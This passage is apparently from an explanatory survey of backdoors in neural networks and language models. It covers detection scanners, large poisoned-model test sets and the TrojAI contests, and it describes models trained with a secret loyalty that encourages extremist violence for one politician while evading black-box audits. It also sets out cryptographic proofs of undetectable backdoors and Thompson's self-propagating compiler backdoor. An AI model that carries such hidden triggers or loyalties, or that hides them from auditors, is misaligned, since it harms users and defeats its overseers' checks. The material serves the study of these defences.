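They also describe the method as needing no knowledge of the payload. This is true of the search but less true of the final test. To recognise flawed code, the team had to run a program that looks for flaws, and a tester who had not thought of flawed code would have no reason to run it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response, and recommends it as one defence among several.

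Triggers that are not fixed phrases are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one related to Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The test used one setting instead of 510 and skipped the scanner's later steps, but those steps depend on the trigger appearing in the text. Some triggers are not contained in a single message. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that depend on several short strings spread over a conversation, and others that activate when someone fine-tunes the model.

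### A test with 800 models

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test set, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion weights and clean models for comparison. The defender in their tests can read the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as complying with harmful requests, but doesn't know whether the model has a trigger or what it would be.

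The most successful method was also the crudest. It tried about 24,000 tokens, one at a time, in around 150 prompts, and ranked them by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had added it to the list themselves. The experiment therefore shows that a defender who tries the right string will recognise it, but not that a defender would think of trying it. This limitation hardly matters for single-token triggers, since a computer can test the whole vocabulary, but it matters a great deal for longer ones.

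More sophisticated searches, which use the slope of the model's loss to improve a string step by step, never recovered a trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, strings that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues still think such searches can be informative, because some poisoned models became unusually easy to jailbreak. A tester could treat that as a warning without knowing the trigger.

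### The TrojAI contests

In all the tests described so far, the people who built a detector also chose the models to try it on. The US intelligence research agency IARPA separated the two jobs in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. IARPA paid teams from universities and companies to write detectors, while other organisations, including NIST, produced models with and without backdoors. The evaluators kept the test models hidden, ran each team's program on them and published the scores. Successive rounds covered image recognition, text, game-playing agents and finally large language models.

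*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches to detecting backdoors. One, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has a reference set of similar ones. In large models, a backdoor's changes are too small a part of the total to stand out.

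Trigger inversion runs the model and works backwards from its outputs, searching for an input pattern that reliably forces a particular result. It takes far more computing, but it was arguably the most successful approach in the contests, especially as models grew. Neither approach carried over easily from one kind of model to another, and teams needed a lot of new work each time the subject changed. A single error rate for the whole programme would therefore mean little.

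The contests also turned up "natural" Trojans, which nobody had planted. If most of the cows in a model's training images are in fields, the model may label anything on grass as a cow. Trigger inversion can then find grass as a pattern that forces the answer "cow". False alarms often come from real weaknesses like this one, which an attacker could exploit, but trigger inversion can't show whether somebody planted them.

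Reese and colleagues call language models a "security crisis" and say that the number of possible inputs makes traditional detection methods infeasible. Microsoft announced its scanner less than two weeks after the date on their report. The scanner reads candidate triggers out of the model's memory, which avoids searching through all those inputs, at least for fixed phrases that the model has memorised. Reese and colleagues also mention abstract concepts and the context of a conversation as possible triggers, and their assessment still looks about right for those. A later section covers a theorem on recovering triggers.

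### Models with a secret loyalty

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026), Lamerton and Roger tested a backdoor with no trigger phrase. They trained models to secretly favour a particular politician. If a user expressed extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the model encouraged the user, even towards violence. In other conversations it behaved like a normal assistant.

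A fixed-trigger backdoor links one phrase to one response. The loyalty is harder to install because the model has to recognise a kind of situation, however the user describes it, and write a response that suits the conversation. In the same model, a fixed-trigger backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples, while after about 60,000 examples the loyalty appeared in only 70% of the conversations that should have triggered it.

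The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. In some training examples, the model encouraged users with extreme intent who supported the chosen politician. In others, the user lacked extreme intent or supported a different politician, and the model refused. These refusals made the loyalty very selective. The finished models showed it in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians and 2.5% of those without extreme intent. A model trained without the refusals showed it in 19% and 22% of these conversations, respectively, and most often for politicians who resembled the chosen one.

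Lamerton and Roger then audited the models at five levels of information. At each level they used five black-box methods, such as asking the model directly about its loyalties or writing the start of its answer for it. The table gives the share of 150 attempts that revealed the loyalty.

| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
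| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The situation that activates this one | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The politician's name | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both the situation and the name | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

As in the audits of Phantom Transfer, success depended heavily on knowing which name to ask about. Auditors who knew the activating situation but not the politician found nothing. The best single result, 33%, came from asking the largest model direct questions when the auditors already had all the information and so had little left to discover.

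The judging model was instructed to accept an answer only if it identified the right politician, the right kind of user and the encouragement of extreme action. Vaguer answers did not count, because models often falsely report secret loyalties when a questioner hints at one. Even so, the researchers found that only 71 of the 106 answers the judging model accepted were genuine. This strict standard is reasonable, but a real auditor might have followed up some of the rejected answers.

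The researchers also used Petri, the automated auditor from the Phantom Transfer tests. Its invented scenarios might have created the activating situation by chance, but at the first three levels they never did. With full information, Petri triggered the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three loyal models. However, the clean version of the smallest model, which had no loyalty training, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, more than its loyal counterpart. Small models evidently go along with an extreme user fairly often, and an auditor without a clean model for comparison could easily mistake that for loyalty.

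An auditor can check a suspicion by repeating the tests with other names and comparing the results. With full information, the question-based methods exposed the medium-sized model's loyalty in 18% of tests that named the right politician, and produced apparent detections in 4% to 8% of tests that named one of four others. The number of possible combinations makes a wider search difficult. Checking 100 politicians in 50 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 100,000 conversations, and the loyalty might be to a company or a government instead.

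Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and asked a language model to rate how concerning each conversation was in samples of 100. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When 3.1% was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. Samples of 100 would contain about 12 and three poisoned conversations respectively, so the model gave its highest rating to fewer than half of them. But a developer needs to find only one to start an investigation. A buyer who receives only the finished model can't use this method, and it would probably miss poison that looks harmless, like the number lists in the previous section.

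The detection rates may be low partly because the loyalty appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in ones that resembled the training data, so there were fewer chances to detect it. Lamerton and Roger did not try white-box methods, but they suggest that probes might detect the loyalty when questioning does not.

### Are these backdoors realistic?

That suggestion is open to the main objection to this line of research. Researchers usually plant their backdoors by fine-tuning a model on a small range of examples (narrow fine-tuning). If this leaves traces of its own, a tool that reads activations may be detecting those traces rather than the backdoor, and it could fail on a model that an attacker had made differently.

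*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's activations can reveal what it was fine-tuned on. The team studied 33 models, 20 of which they had fine-tuned to believe false facts. Other researchers had trained the remaining 13 to give bad advice, love cats or play a guessing game. The team ran each model and its original version on the same random, unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. When they added this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary questions, it wrote text like its fine-tuning data. For instance, a model trained on false facts about baking responded to a request for a joke with something like a recipe.

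The team gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had learned. After asking each model five more questions, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of the models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but did not have the results identified it for 39%.

The cause seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss a little by making baking-related words more likely, whatever the subject. In two of three models, cancelling this bias made the model better at predicting ordinary text and worse at predicting its fine-tuning data. Broad training, such as that used to turn a model into a chatbot, left little or no trace. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow data removed most of the bias, although it weakened what some models had learned.

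Anthropic had raised the same doubt about its probes a year and a half earlier, noting that the strong signal might be an artefact of how the team inserted the backdoors. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too easy a test. Anthropic's experiment provides very little evidence about its main concern, models that become deceptive without anyone intending it. The experiment is much closer to the case of an attacker who plants a backdoor on purpose.

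Some attackers would use narrow fine-tuning, because it is the cheapest way to alter an open model before uploading it to a public library. Microsoft designed its scanner for this case. The scanner found the backdoors in both of the models Microsoft took from Hugging Face, though other people had made those models to imitate the 2024 experiment. The traces of fine-tuning are also fairly durable. Minder and colleagues got equally good results when they compared a fine-tuned chatbot with the model as it was before chat training, so a defender may not need the exact model that the attacker started from.

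The objection applies to some results more than others. Extra traces make a backdoor easier to find, so they could explain why a detector succeeded but not why one failed. They therefore cast more doubt on the 99% figure for probes than on the scanner's misses. They also matter little for the black-box audits of secret loyalties, which did not use activations. None of the 33 models in the study of traces had a triggered backdoor, so researchers can still only infer how far its findings apply to models that do.

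Researchers can also make the tests harder by using less poisoned data. In ToxScreen, poisoned examples make up at most 10% of the training mixture. Lamerton and Roger found that the loyalty they had trained into their model still appeared in 55.5% of the conversations meant to trigger it when only 3.1% of the training data was poisoned. The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned during pretraining would be an even harder test, because only 0.1% of their pretraining text was poisoned and all of their later training data was clean.

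## Mathematical proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Cryptographers can sometimes design a backdoor and prove that any efficient method of finding it, including methods not yet invented, would also solve a mathematical problem that researchers believe to be infeasible. Several such proofs now exist for neural networks. Each applies only to certain models, testers with certain kinds of access, and attackers who can reach certain parts of the training process.

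### A trigger that only one person can write

Software companies use digital signatures to show that an update comes from them. A signature scheme has a secret key, which its owner uses to compute a signature for any message, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. In a secure scheme, nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures for many other messages of their choice. Secure schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

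Take the dishonest company from the first section, which builds a loan model for a bank and wants to sell approvals. It could make the model look for a password in the last digits of each application. But anyone who read the model could find the password, and a customer who had bought one approval could pass it on. Goldwasser and colleagues used a signature instead. They divided each input x into three parts: most of the content (w), one bit for the answer the attacker wants (y), and some bits with room for a signature (σ). If h is the honest model, the backdoored one is

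h̃(w, y, σ) = y if σ is a valid signature for (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

To activate the backdoor, the company sets y, signs (w, y) with its secret key and writes the signature into σ. With a 512-bit signature, this changes at most 513 bits. A loan application may not have room for this, but a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and changing the last bit of 513 of them would be unnoticeable.

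If forging signatures is infeasible, then finding the backdoor through queries is provably infeasible too. The original model and the backdoored model h̃ give the same answer to every input that doesn't contain a valid signature, so a tester can tell them apart only by submitting an input that does. A forger who has only a stranger's public key can still build h̃, let the tester query it, and check every query for a valid signature. If the tester notices a difference in 10% of attempts, the forger obtains a signature in at least 10% of attempts.

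The earlier calculation about random testing assumed that the tester picks inputs blindly. This proof also covers a tester who chooses each query based on all the previous answers.

The backdoor is also non-replicable: seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone create new ones. A bank that caught one fraudulent application could block it but could not work out what the next one would look like. A later section covers the XZ Utils backdoor, which used a secret key in a similar way in a real program.

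Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to hide the part of the network that checks signatures, so a tester with white-box access to the weights may recognise it and extract the public key. The tester still couldn't write an input that triggers the backdoor, but could use the key to run the same check on every incoming application and reject any that passed. The researchers also showed how to build the check as a shallow network that looks more like a trained one, though they could not prove that it would escape notice.

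A buyer who doesn't inspect the network may not be able to remove the backdoor by retraining it. On ordinary inputs the signature check always fails by a wide margin, so its weights don't affect the loss and training doesn't change them. Running three copies of a network side by side and taking a majority vote extends this resistance to the whole network. Changing any one weight can alter at most one vote, so the output stays the same and further training has no effect. A buyer who tried to fine-tune such a network would find that nothing changed, which would itself be suspicious.

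### A direction hidden in random numbers

For testers who can read every weight, the same team designed a different backdoor. It works in a random features model, a simple network with one hidden layer. Unit i of that layer computes

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where gᵢ is a list of random numbers, one for each number in the input, and bᵢ is a random shift. Training leaves these alone and sets only the weights wᵢ of the last layer. The network answers yes or no according to whether Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ(x) is positive or negative.

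An honest trainer draws the numbers in gᵢ from a normal distribution. The attacker first chooses a secret list s of numbers, mostly zeros, and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · s is extremely close to a whole number plus a half, such as 3.5 or −1.5. The attacker leaves everything else unchanged, including the training data and the learning algorithm.

Adding s to an input activates the backdoor. If gᵢ · s is 3.5, the angle inside the cosine moves by three and a half turns. The three whole turns make no difference, but the half turn reverses the sign. In general, for any whole number k,

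cos(θ + 2π(k + ½)) = −cos θ

Every hidden unit changes sign, so their sum does too, and the answer flips from yes to no or vice versa. The proof assumes the sum is not too close to zero to begin with, because gᵢ · s is only approximately a whole number plus a half.

Each gᵢ is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the input. Honestly generated points form a smooth cloud, while the attacker's lie in thin parallel sheets, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. A tester who knew the direction of s would see the sheets at once. The cloud looks normal from other directions, and there are far too many directions to try.

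Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an efficient method of telling the two clouds apart would also solve certain problems about lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points formed by adding whole-number multiples of a set of vectors. One of the problems is to estimate the shortest distance between two points in the grid. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible in high dimensions, even for quantum computers, and much of the cryptography designed to withstand such computers depends on similar problems.

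The attacker needs to tamper only with the random number generator. A buyer could choose the training data, verify every training step and read all the weights, and still receive a backdoored model if the trainer supplied the random numbers.

The construction has some weaknesses that the signature backdoor lacks. Anyone who sees an input before and after activation can subtract one from the other to get s, then use s to activate the backdoor on any other input. The researchers also didn't prove that the backdoor would survive further training of the hidden layer, which most networks undergo. They designed a similar backdoor for one-hidden-layer networks with another common type of unit.

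### Why certificates of robustness fail

The result also affects attempts to certify that a model is robust, meaning that it has no adversarial examples. These are inputs that a model gets wrong because of a tiny, carefully chosen change, and neural networks often have them even when nobody has tampered with the model.

Suppose some training method always produces robust models, and an attacker has an undetectable backdoor for that method. Every input to a backdoored model then has an adversarial example close by, but no efficient test can distinguish the model from a robust one. An efficient test that passes the robust models must also pass almost all of the backdoored ones, so passing it is little evidence of robustness when the model comes from an untrusted trainer. The same reasoning would apply to future training methods, provided they too allow an undetectable backdoor.

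It does not stop the buyer from making the model more robust after delivery. If a model's outputs lie between −1 and 1, the buyer can add random noise to the input many times and average the results. When the noise has standard deviation σ, the averaged outputs for two inputs x and x′ differ by at most

(e√2/σ) × (distance between x and x′)

For σ = 10 and a change of length 1, this is about 0.38. The bound holds no matter who built the model. But more noise also blurs real differences between inputs, so the buyer can't keep increasing it to counter an attacker who expects the defense.

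### Backdoors that more computing power cannot expose

The random features backdoor is only computationally undetectable, so a tester with unlimited computing power could find it. The statistically undetectable backdoors that Bogdanov and colleagues described in July 2026 don't have this weakness, but the proof covers only networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the n numbers of the input by a random matrix A with normally distributed entries and passes on only m numbers, where m is much smaller than n. Training does not change this layer.
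- The later layers roughly preserve distances, so they neither push similar inputs far apart nor squeeze different ones together.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

Many common networks don't qualify. For example, an image classifier with ten labels usually violates the second condition because it has to compress its results into ten numbers at the end.

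This backdoor makes the model treat two different inputs as nearly the same, but it doesn't let its owner choose the model's answer. The key is a list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, every later layer receives nearly the same values for x + z as for x. If a system compares the model's outputs to decide whether two pictures match, the owner could add z to a picture, or a multiple of z for a larger change, and the altered picture would pass for the original.

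To plant the backdoor, the attacker first chooses z, then draws each row of A at random from those whose product with z is tiny. This is easy, but finding a suitable z for a matrix that somebody else has drawn is infeasible under standard assumptions about lattices. The procedure slightly distorts the distribution of matrices, because the attacker is more likely to draw a matrix that suits many choices of z. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that the number of suitable choices varies so little between matrices that the total variation distance between backdoored and honest models is only of order √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors.

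The paper defines the strength of a backdoor as the smallest difference in outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve with two distinct inputs, divided by the difference that the owner can achieve. The guaranteed strength grows as 2^(n/m) divided by √(nm) and by the amount the later layers distort distances. The table shows some values for n = 1,000,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors and assuming no distortion in the later layers.

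| m | Distance, √(m/n) | 2^(n/m) | 2^(n/m) ÷ √(nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.32 | 1,024 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | 3 × 10²⁹⁶ |

Compressing the input more makes the backdoor both stronger and harder to detect. With m = 100,000, the guaranteed strength is below one, so the theorem guarantees the owner nothing. With m = 10,000, it is enormous in theory, but the proof allows calculations with as many digits as necessary. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven digits, and its rounding errors would be much larger than the differences involved.

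A distance of 0.1 is not negligible, because the best possible tester could be right 55% of the time instead of 50%. Cryptographers normally want the advantage over guessing to be too small for anyone ever to notice. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a simple test, adding up the squares of all the entries of A, that gets close to the limit. With m = 10,000, an honest matrix gives a total of about 10 billion, with a standard deviation of about 141,000. The total for a backdoored matrix is lower by about 10,000 on average, or 0.07 standard deviations, so a tester who used only this sum would be right about 51.4% of the time.

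That advantage is nearly useless for one model, but it grows with the number of models tested. If a supplier had delivered 1,000 such models, either all clean or all backdoored, combining the sums would give the right answer about 87% of the time. A supplier could reduce the risk of detection by choosing a smaller m or planting fewer backdoors.

The team tried the method on small pictures of clothing, with a first layer that reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the network's output was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. This shows that a network can meet the three conditions and still learn something useful. However, √(256/784) is 0.57, so the theorem gives almost no protection against detection at this size.

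In separate tests on a single layer with n = 100, the planted z gave an output about 200 to 400 million times smaller than the smallest output that any of three search methods found. The statistical guarantee does not cover a backdoor this strong in such a small layer. The researchers think it may still be computationally undetectable, but they have not proved it.

They also applied their measure to the random features backdoor from 2022 and found that its strength is less than one. An outsider without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the key provides, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The backdoor is still undetectable, as Goldwasser and colleagues had proved, but they had not checked whether it gives its owner an advantage over outsiders, and it does not.

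A developer could also use the same mechanism honestly, by planting a z, publishing the model and later revealing z to prove who trained it.

### Making the weights unreadable

An attacker can also hide the backdoor's mechanism by obfuscating the whole network. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its code makes no sense to a reader. Under indistinguishability obfuscation, if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

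In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) considered developers who obfuscate every model before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets or private training data. They proved that an attacker could then plant a backdoor that is both non-replicable and undetectable even to someone who reads the weights. Neither of the 2022 constructions has both properties. The proof also assumes that one-way functions exist, because obfuscation alone isn't enough when the honest and backdoored models compute different functions, as they do here on triggered inputs.

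An attacker can't hide a key in the last digits of a language model's input, because the input is text rather than numbers. Kalavasis and colleagues instead suggest steganography, which hides a message in innocent-looking choices, such as which of several suitable words to use.

The result depends on honest developers also obfuscating their models. If only the attacker did, the obfuscation itself would be grounds for suspicion. Known obfuscation methods are also far too slow for real networks, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical.

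In 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues compiled cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, according to Kaneko (2026) in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. They aimed to make the backdoor "unelicitable", meaning that a tester with full access to the weights still cannot make the payload appear. An unelicitable backdoor is not necessarily undetectable, since a tester might notice the unusual weights without being able to trigger the payload.

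### What poisoned labels cannot do

In all of these constructions, the attacker controls the random numbers, the weights or the whole model, whereas most attacks in earlier sections used only poisoned training data. Kaneko proved that attackers limited to one common form of poisoning cannot get the same kind of cryptographic protection.

Let V be the trigger rule, so that V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and V(x) = 0 if it isn't. The attacker collects inputs x₁, …, xₘ and labels them by this rule, pairing the triggers with the payload and the rest with normal answers. Call this labelled set S. Nothing else in the training depends on V. The attacker trains a model on S, and B checks whether the finished model produces the payload for a given input. Now define

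h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

If the backdoor works, h(x) equals V(x) for nearly every input. Computing h requires only labelled examples and the normal training procedure, so the procedure that installs the backdoor is also a method of learning V from examples.

Poisoned labels therefore can't install a rule that no efficient method can learn from examples. When poisoned labels do install a rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover it about as accurately. For example, if a backdoor responds to 95% of triggers and 2% of other inputs, the defender's copy would be wrong on at most about 5% of inputs. A secret key doesn't change this, because it can affect the model only through the labels, which the defender also has.

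Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied each number by a secret coefficient, added the results, and divided the sum by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. The attacker trained on 10,000 triggers, and the defender also had 10,000.

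With the easy rule, the attackers' models separated new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders recovered the rule with 85% to 93% accuracy. With the hard rule, both accuracies were about 50%, no better than guessing. The attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples but had not learned a rule that worked on new ones.

Three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers, gave similar results. The attackers' accuracy averaged between 79% and 90%, and the defenders' accuracy was within 2 percentage points of the attackers' for each attack. Designing these attacks to escape particular detectors did not make their rules any harder to learn.

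The result is of limited use to a defender, who first has to get the labelled examples, including real triggers. Anyone who has thousands of triggered inputs already knows that the model has a backdoor, and if the trigger is a fixed phrase, a handful of examples would reveal it without this result. The result matters most for triggers such as a writing style, where blocking old examples achieves little because the attacker can keep producing new ones.

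Tools that reconstruct triggers, like those in the previous section, can supply some of the examples. Kaneko used one such tool on backdoors that required several strings to appear together. When the trigger had one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

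The theorem concerns recovering a trigger rule, so it doesn't show how to detect or remove a backdoor. It also assumes that the attacker's secret enters only through the labels. The table compares labels with the other channels.

| How the backdoor enters | Example | What a tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned data | Sleeper agents, backdoors based on writing style | Recover the rule, given enough labelled triggers |
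| Random numbers used in training | Random features (Goldwasser and colleagues), compressed first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Detect little or nothing, even from the weights |
| An extra part in the finished model | Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Find nothing through queries, but possibly recognise the check in the weights |
| Weights written by hand | Cryptographic circuits (Draguns and colleagues) | Read the weights, but not produce the payload |
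| An obfuscated model | Obfuscated networks (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Detect nothing efficiently, if honest models look the same |

Kaneko lists further channels. An attacker might use a secret key to choose the poisoned inputs as well as their labels. Or the model might send each input to an outside server that decides whether it is a trigger, in which case the defender should watch the network connection.

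### Checking one input at a time

"Undetectable" here means that a tester who has only the model cannot detect the backdoor. A defender who is running the model also has each input as it arrives, and can check whether that input is a trigger. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a blog post, calls the first approach static detection and the second dynamic detection.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats dynamic detection as a game. The attacker chooses an honest model f, and then a trigger x* is drawn at random from the normal inputs. The attacker builds a second model, f*, which gives a different answer for x* but agrees with f on all but a small fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must decide which pair it received.

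The random choice of trigger matters. An attacker who could choose both models after seeing the trigger x* could start with a model that behaved oddly at x* and call the repaired version the backdoored one. No defence could then tell the two cases apart.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win by predicting what the model should output for the suspicious input. The defender collects random inputs and the model's outputs for them, bases the prediction on these, and compares it with the model's actual output for the suspicious input. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote makes the prediction more reliable.

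How well this works depends on the VC dimension of the class of models, which measures how flexible they are. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which some model in the class can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. If it is 100 and a backdoor affects one input in a million, a sample of 100,000 inputs has at most about a 10% chance of including an affected one, and the majority vote makes that risk harmless. On a clean sample, the best-known prediction method is wrong at most about 100 times in 100,000. In general, the chance of failure is proportional to the VC dimension times ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects.

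The defence therefore works better against backdoors with rarer triggers. Random testing has almost no chance of finding a trigger that occurs once in 10³⁹ inputs, but with a trigger that rare, almost all of the model's other answers are unaffected by the backdoor, so they are good evidence of what the model should output.

Defending against backdoors can require too much computation to be practical. Christiano and colleagues proved that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of models from examples, an efficient defence exists for that class. The reverse does not hold, because some classes are easier to defend than to learn. For moderately sized decision trees with uniformly random inputs, checking an input for a backdoor trigger takes no longer than running the model once. But if indistinguishability obfuscation exists, no efficient defence works for every circuit of moderate size.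 Neural networks can imitate any such circuit, so no efficient defence would work for all of them either. A defence might still work for the networks that normal training produces, which are presumably a much narrower group.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) shows how to get reliable answers from a suspect model when the correct answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns.

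The idea is easiest to see for a linear rule f, where f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). Instead of asking the model about x, the defender picks a random r, asks about x + r and about r, and subtracts:

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

If the inputs are of a suitable kind, such as strings of bits, x + r and r are each completely random on their own. The defender never submits x, so the attacker can't prepare the model for it. Suppose the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, chosen however the attacker likes. Each calculation then fails at most 2% of the time, and the majority of five calculations with different values of r fails less than once in 10,000. Even if the model had the signature backdoor from the start of this section, the defender would get the right answer without noticing the backdoor.

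Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare this with adding noise to the input. Adding noise tests only inputs near x, so an attacker can defeat it by corrupting all of them. Random values of r spread the queries over all possible inputs, and the attacker can't corrupt a large share of those without making the model visibly inaccurate. The defender needs some clean data to check the model's accuracy, but much less than training a new model would take.

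The methods in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* require the correct answers to be close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function largely determined by a few strong periodic patterns. Nobody has shown that recognising photographs or writing code has this kind of structure. The paper leaves open whether other patterns, more common in real data, would also work. Its methods use only the model's answers, and a defender who can also read the weights might do better.

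### If the cryptography fails

The computational guarantees in this section all depend on unproven assumptions, some safer than others. The signature backdoor needs only one secure signature scheme. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Someone who had used HAWK to secure a backdoor might lose exclusive control of it, but other schemes would remain available.

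The proof that the random features backdoor is undetectable assumes that lattice problems are hard for quantum computers. Sandle (2026), in *Q&A*, reports that Anthropic published four papers on 30 November describing a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Those standards use lattices with a special structure, while the proof concerns lattices in general, so an attack on the standards need not work on the general problems. If a quantum attack extended to the general problems, the proof would no longer apply, but a tester with an ordinary computer might be no closer to finding the backdoor.

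On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the US post-quantum standards. Bogdanov and colleagues had written in July that they did not expect neural networks to break any standardised cryptography.

If the lattice problems turned out to be easy, the backdoor in the compressed first layer would be as hard to detect as before, because the statistical guarantee holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. But outsiders could then find their own pairs of inputs that the network confuses, so the backdoor's owner could lose the advantage it was meant to provide.

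## The compiler that inserts its own backdoor

A malicious compiler can put a backdoor in a program even if the program's source code, the text that programmers write, contains none. A compiler is software that translates source code into an executable, a long series of numbers that stand for simple machine instructions. The computer runs the executable, and hardly anyone can follow a large one. A backdoor should be easier to find in ordinary software than in a neural network because people can read source code, but reading it won't reveal a backdoor that the compiler added.

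A compiler is itself a program that has to be compiled. Developers often write a compiler in the language it translates and use the existing version to compile the next one. An attacker can exploit this to pass a backdoor from version to version without leaving it in the source code.

### From Multics to Thompson's lecture

Paul Karger and Roger Schell raised this possibility in 1974, in a security review of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. *Thirty Years Later* (2002) describes how they also planted backdoors to see whether anyone would notice. The manufacturer, Honeywell, unknowingly shipped one of them to the Pentagon. It was harmless, but changing a single instruction would have made it malicious. Their report hinted at the backdoor, yet nobody found it until about a year after publication, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

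The Air Force's contract required Honeywell to supply the source code so that the Pentagon could compile the system itself. The 1974 report pointed out that a compromised compiler could defeat this precaution by adding a backdoor to the operating system while compiling it. The compiler could also detect when it was compiling itself and copy the malicious code into the new version.

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, read about the idea and built it. He explained how in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), and credited the idea to an "Unknown Air Force Document" because he could no longer identify the report. Karger and Schell later sent him a copy.

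### Three stages

Thompson began with a program that prints its own source code. This sounds impossible, because the program would have to contain a copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on. The solution is to store the text once and use it twice. An English sentence can do the same:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

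Following this instruction produces a copy of the instruction. A program that works this way can also contain any amount of extra code and reproduce that too.

The second stage shows how a compiler can retain information that no longer appears in its source. Programmers write special characters as short codes, such as \v for a vertical tab, which the computer stores as the number 11. Thompson wanted the compiler's source to contain, in effect, the instruction "when you read \v, output \v". The existing compiler rejected this because it had no definition for \v. He therefore wrote "output 11", compiled that version and installed it. He could then change the source back to "output \v", and the new compiler accepted it. The number 11 was no longer in the source, but every later version of the compiler inherited it from the one before.

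In the third stage, Thompson taught the compiler two malicious rules in the same way. When the compiler compiles the program that checks login passwords, the first rule adds a secret password that works for any account. When it compiles its own source, the second rule uses the self-reproducing technique from the first stage to add both rules to the new compiler.

| Step | Compiler's source | Compiler's executable |
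|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Clean | Clean |
| Add both rules to the source and compile it | Backdoored | Backdoored |
| Restore the original source | Clean | Backdoored |
| Compile the clean source with the installed compiler | Clean | Backdoored |

From the third step on, a reviewer could read every line of the compiler and the login program and find nothing wrong. Recompiling everything from clean source doesn't help, because that still uses the backdoored compiler. Examining the executable might reveal the attack. But according to *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a 2009 dissertation by David A. Wheeler, Thompson also altered the disassembler, a tool that turns executables back into readable instructions, to conceal it.

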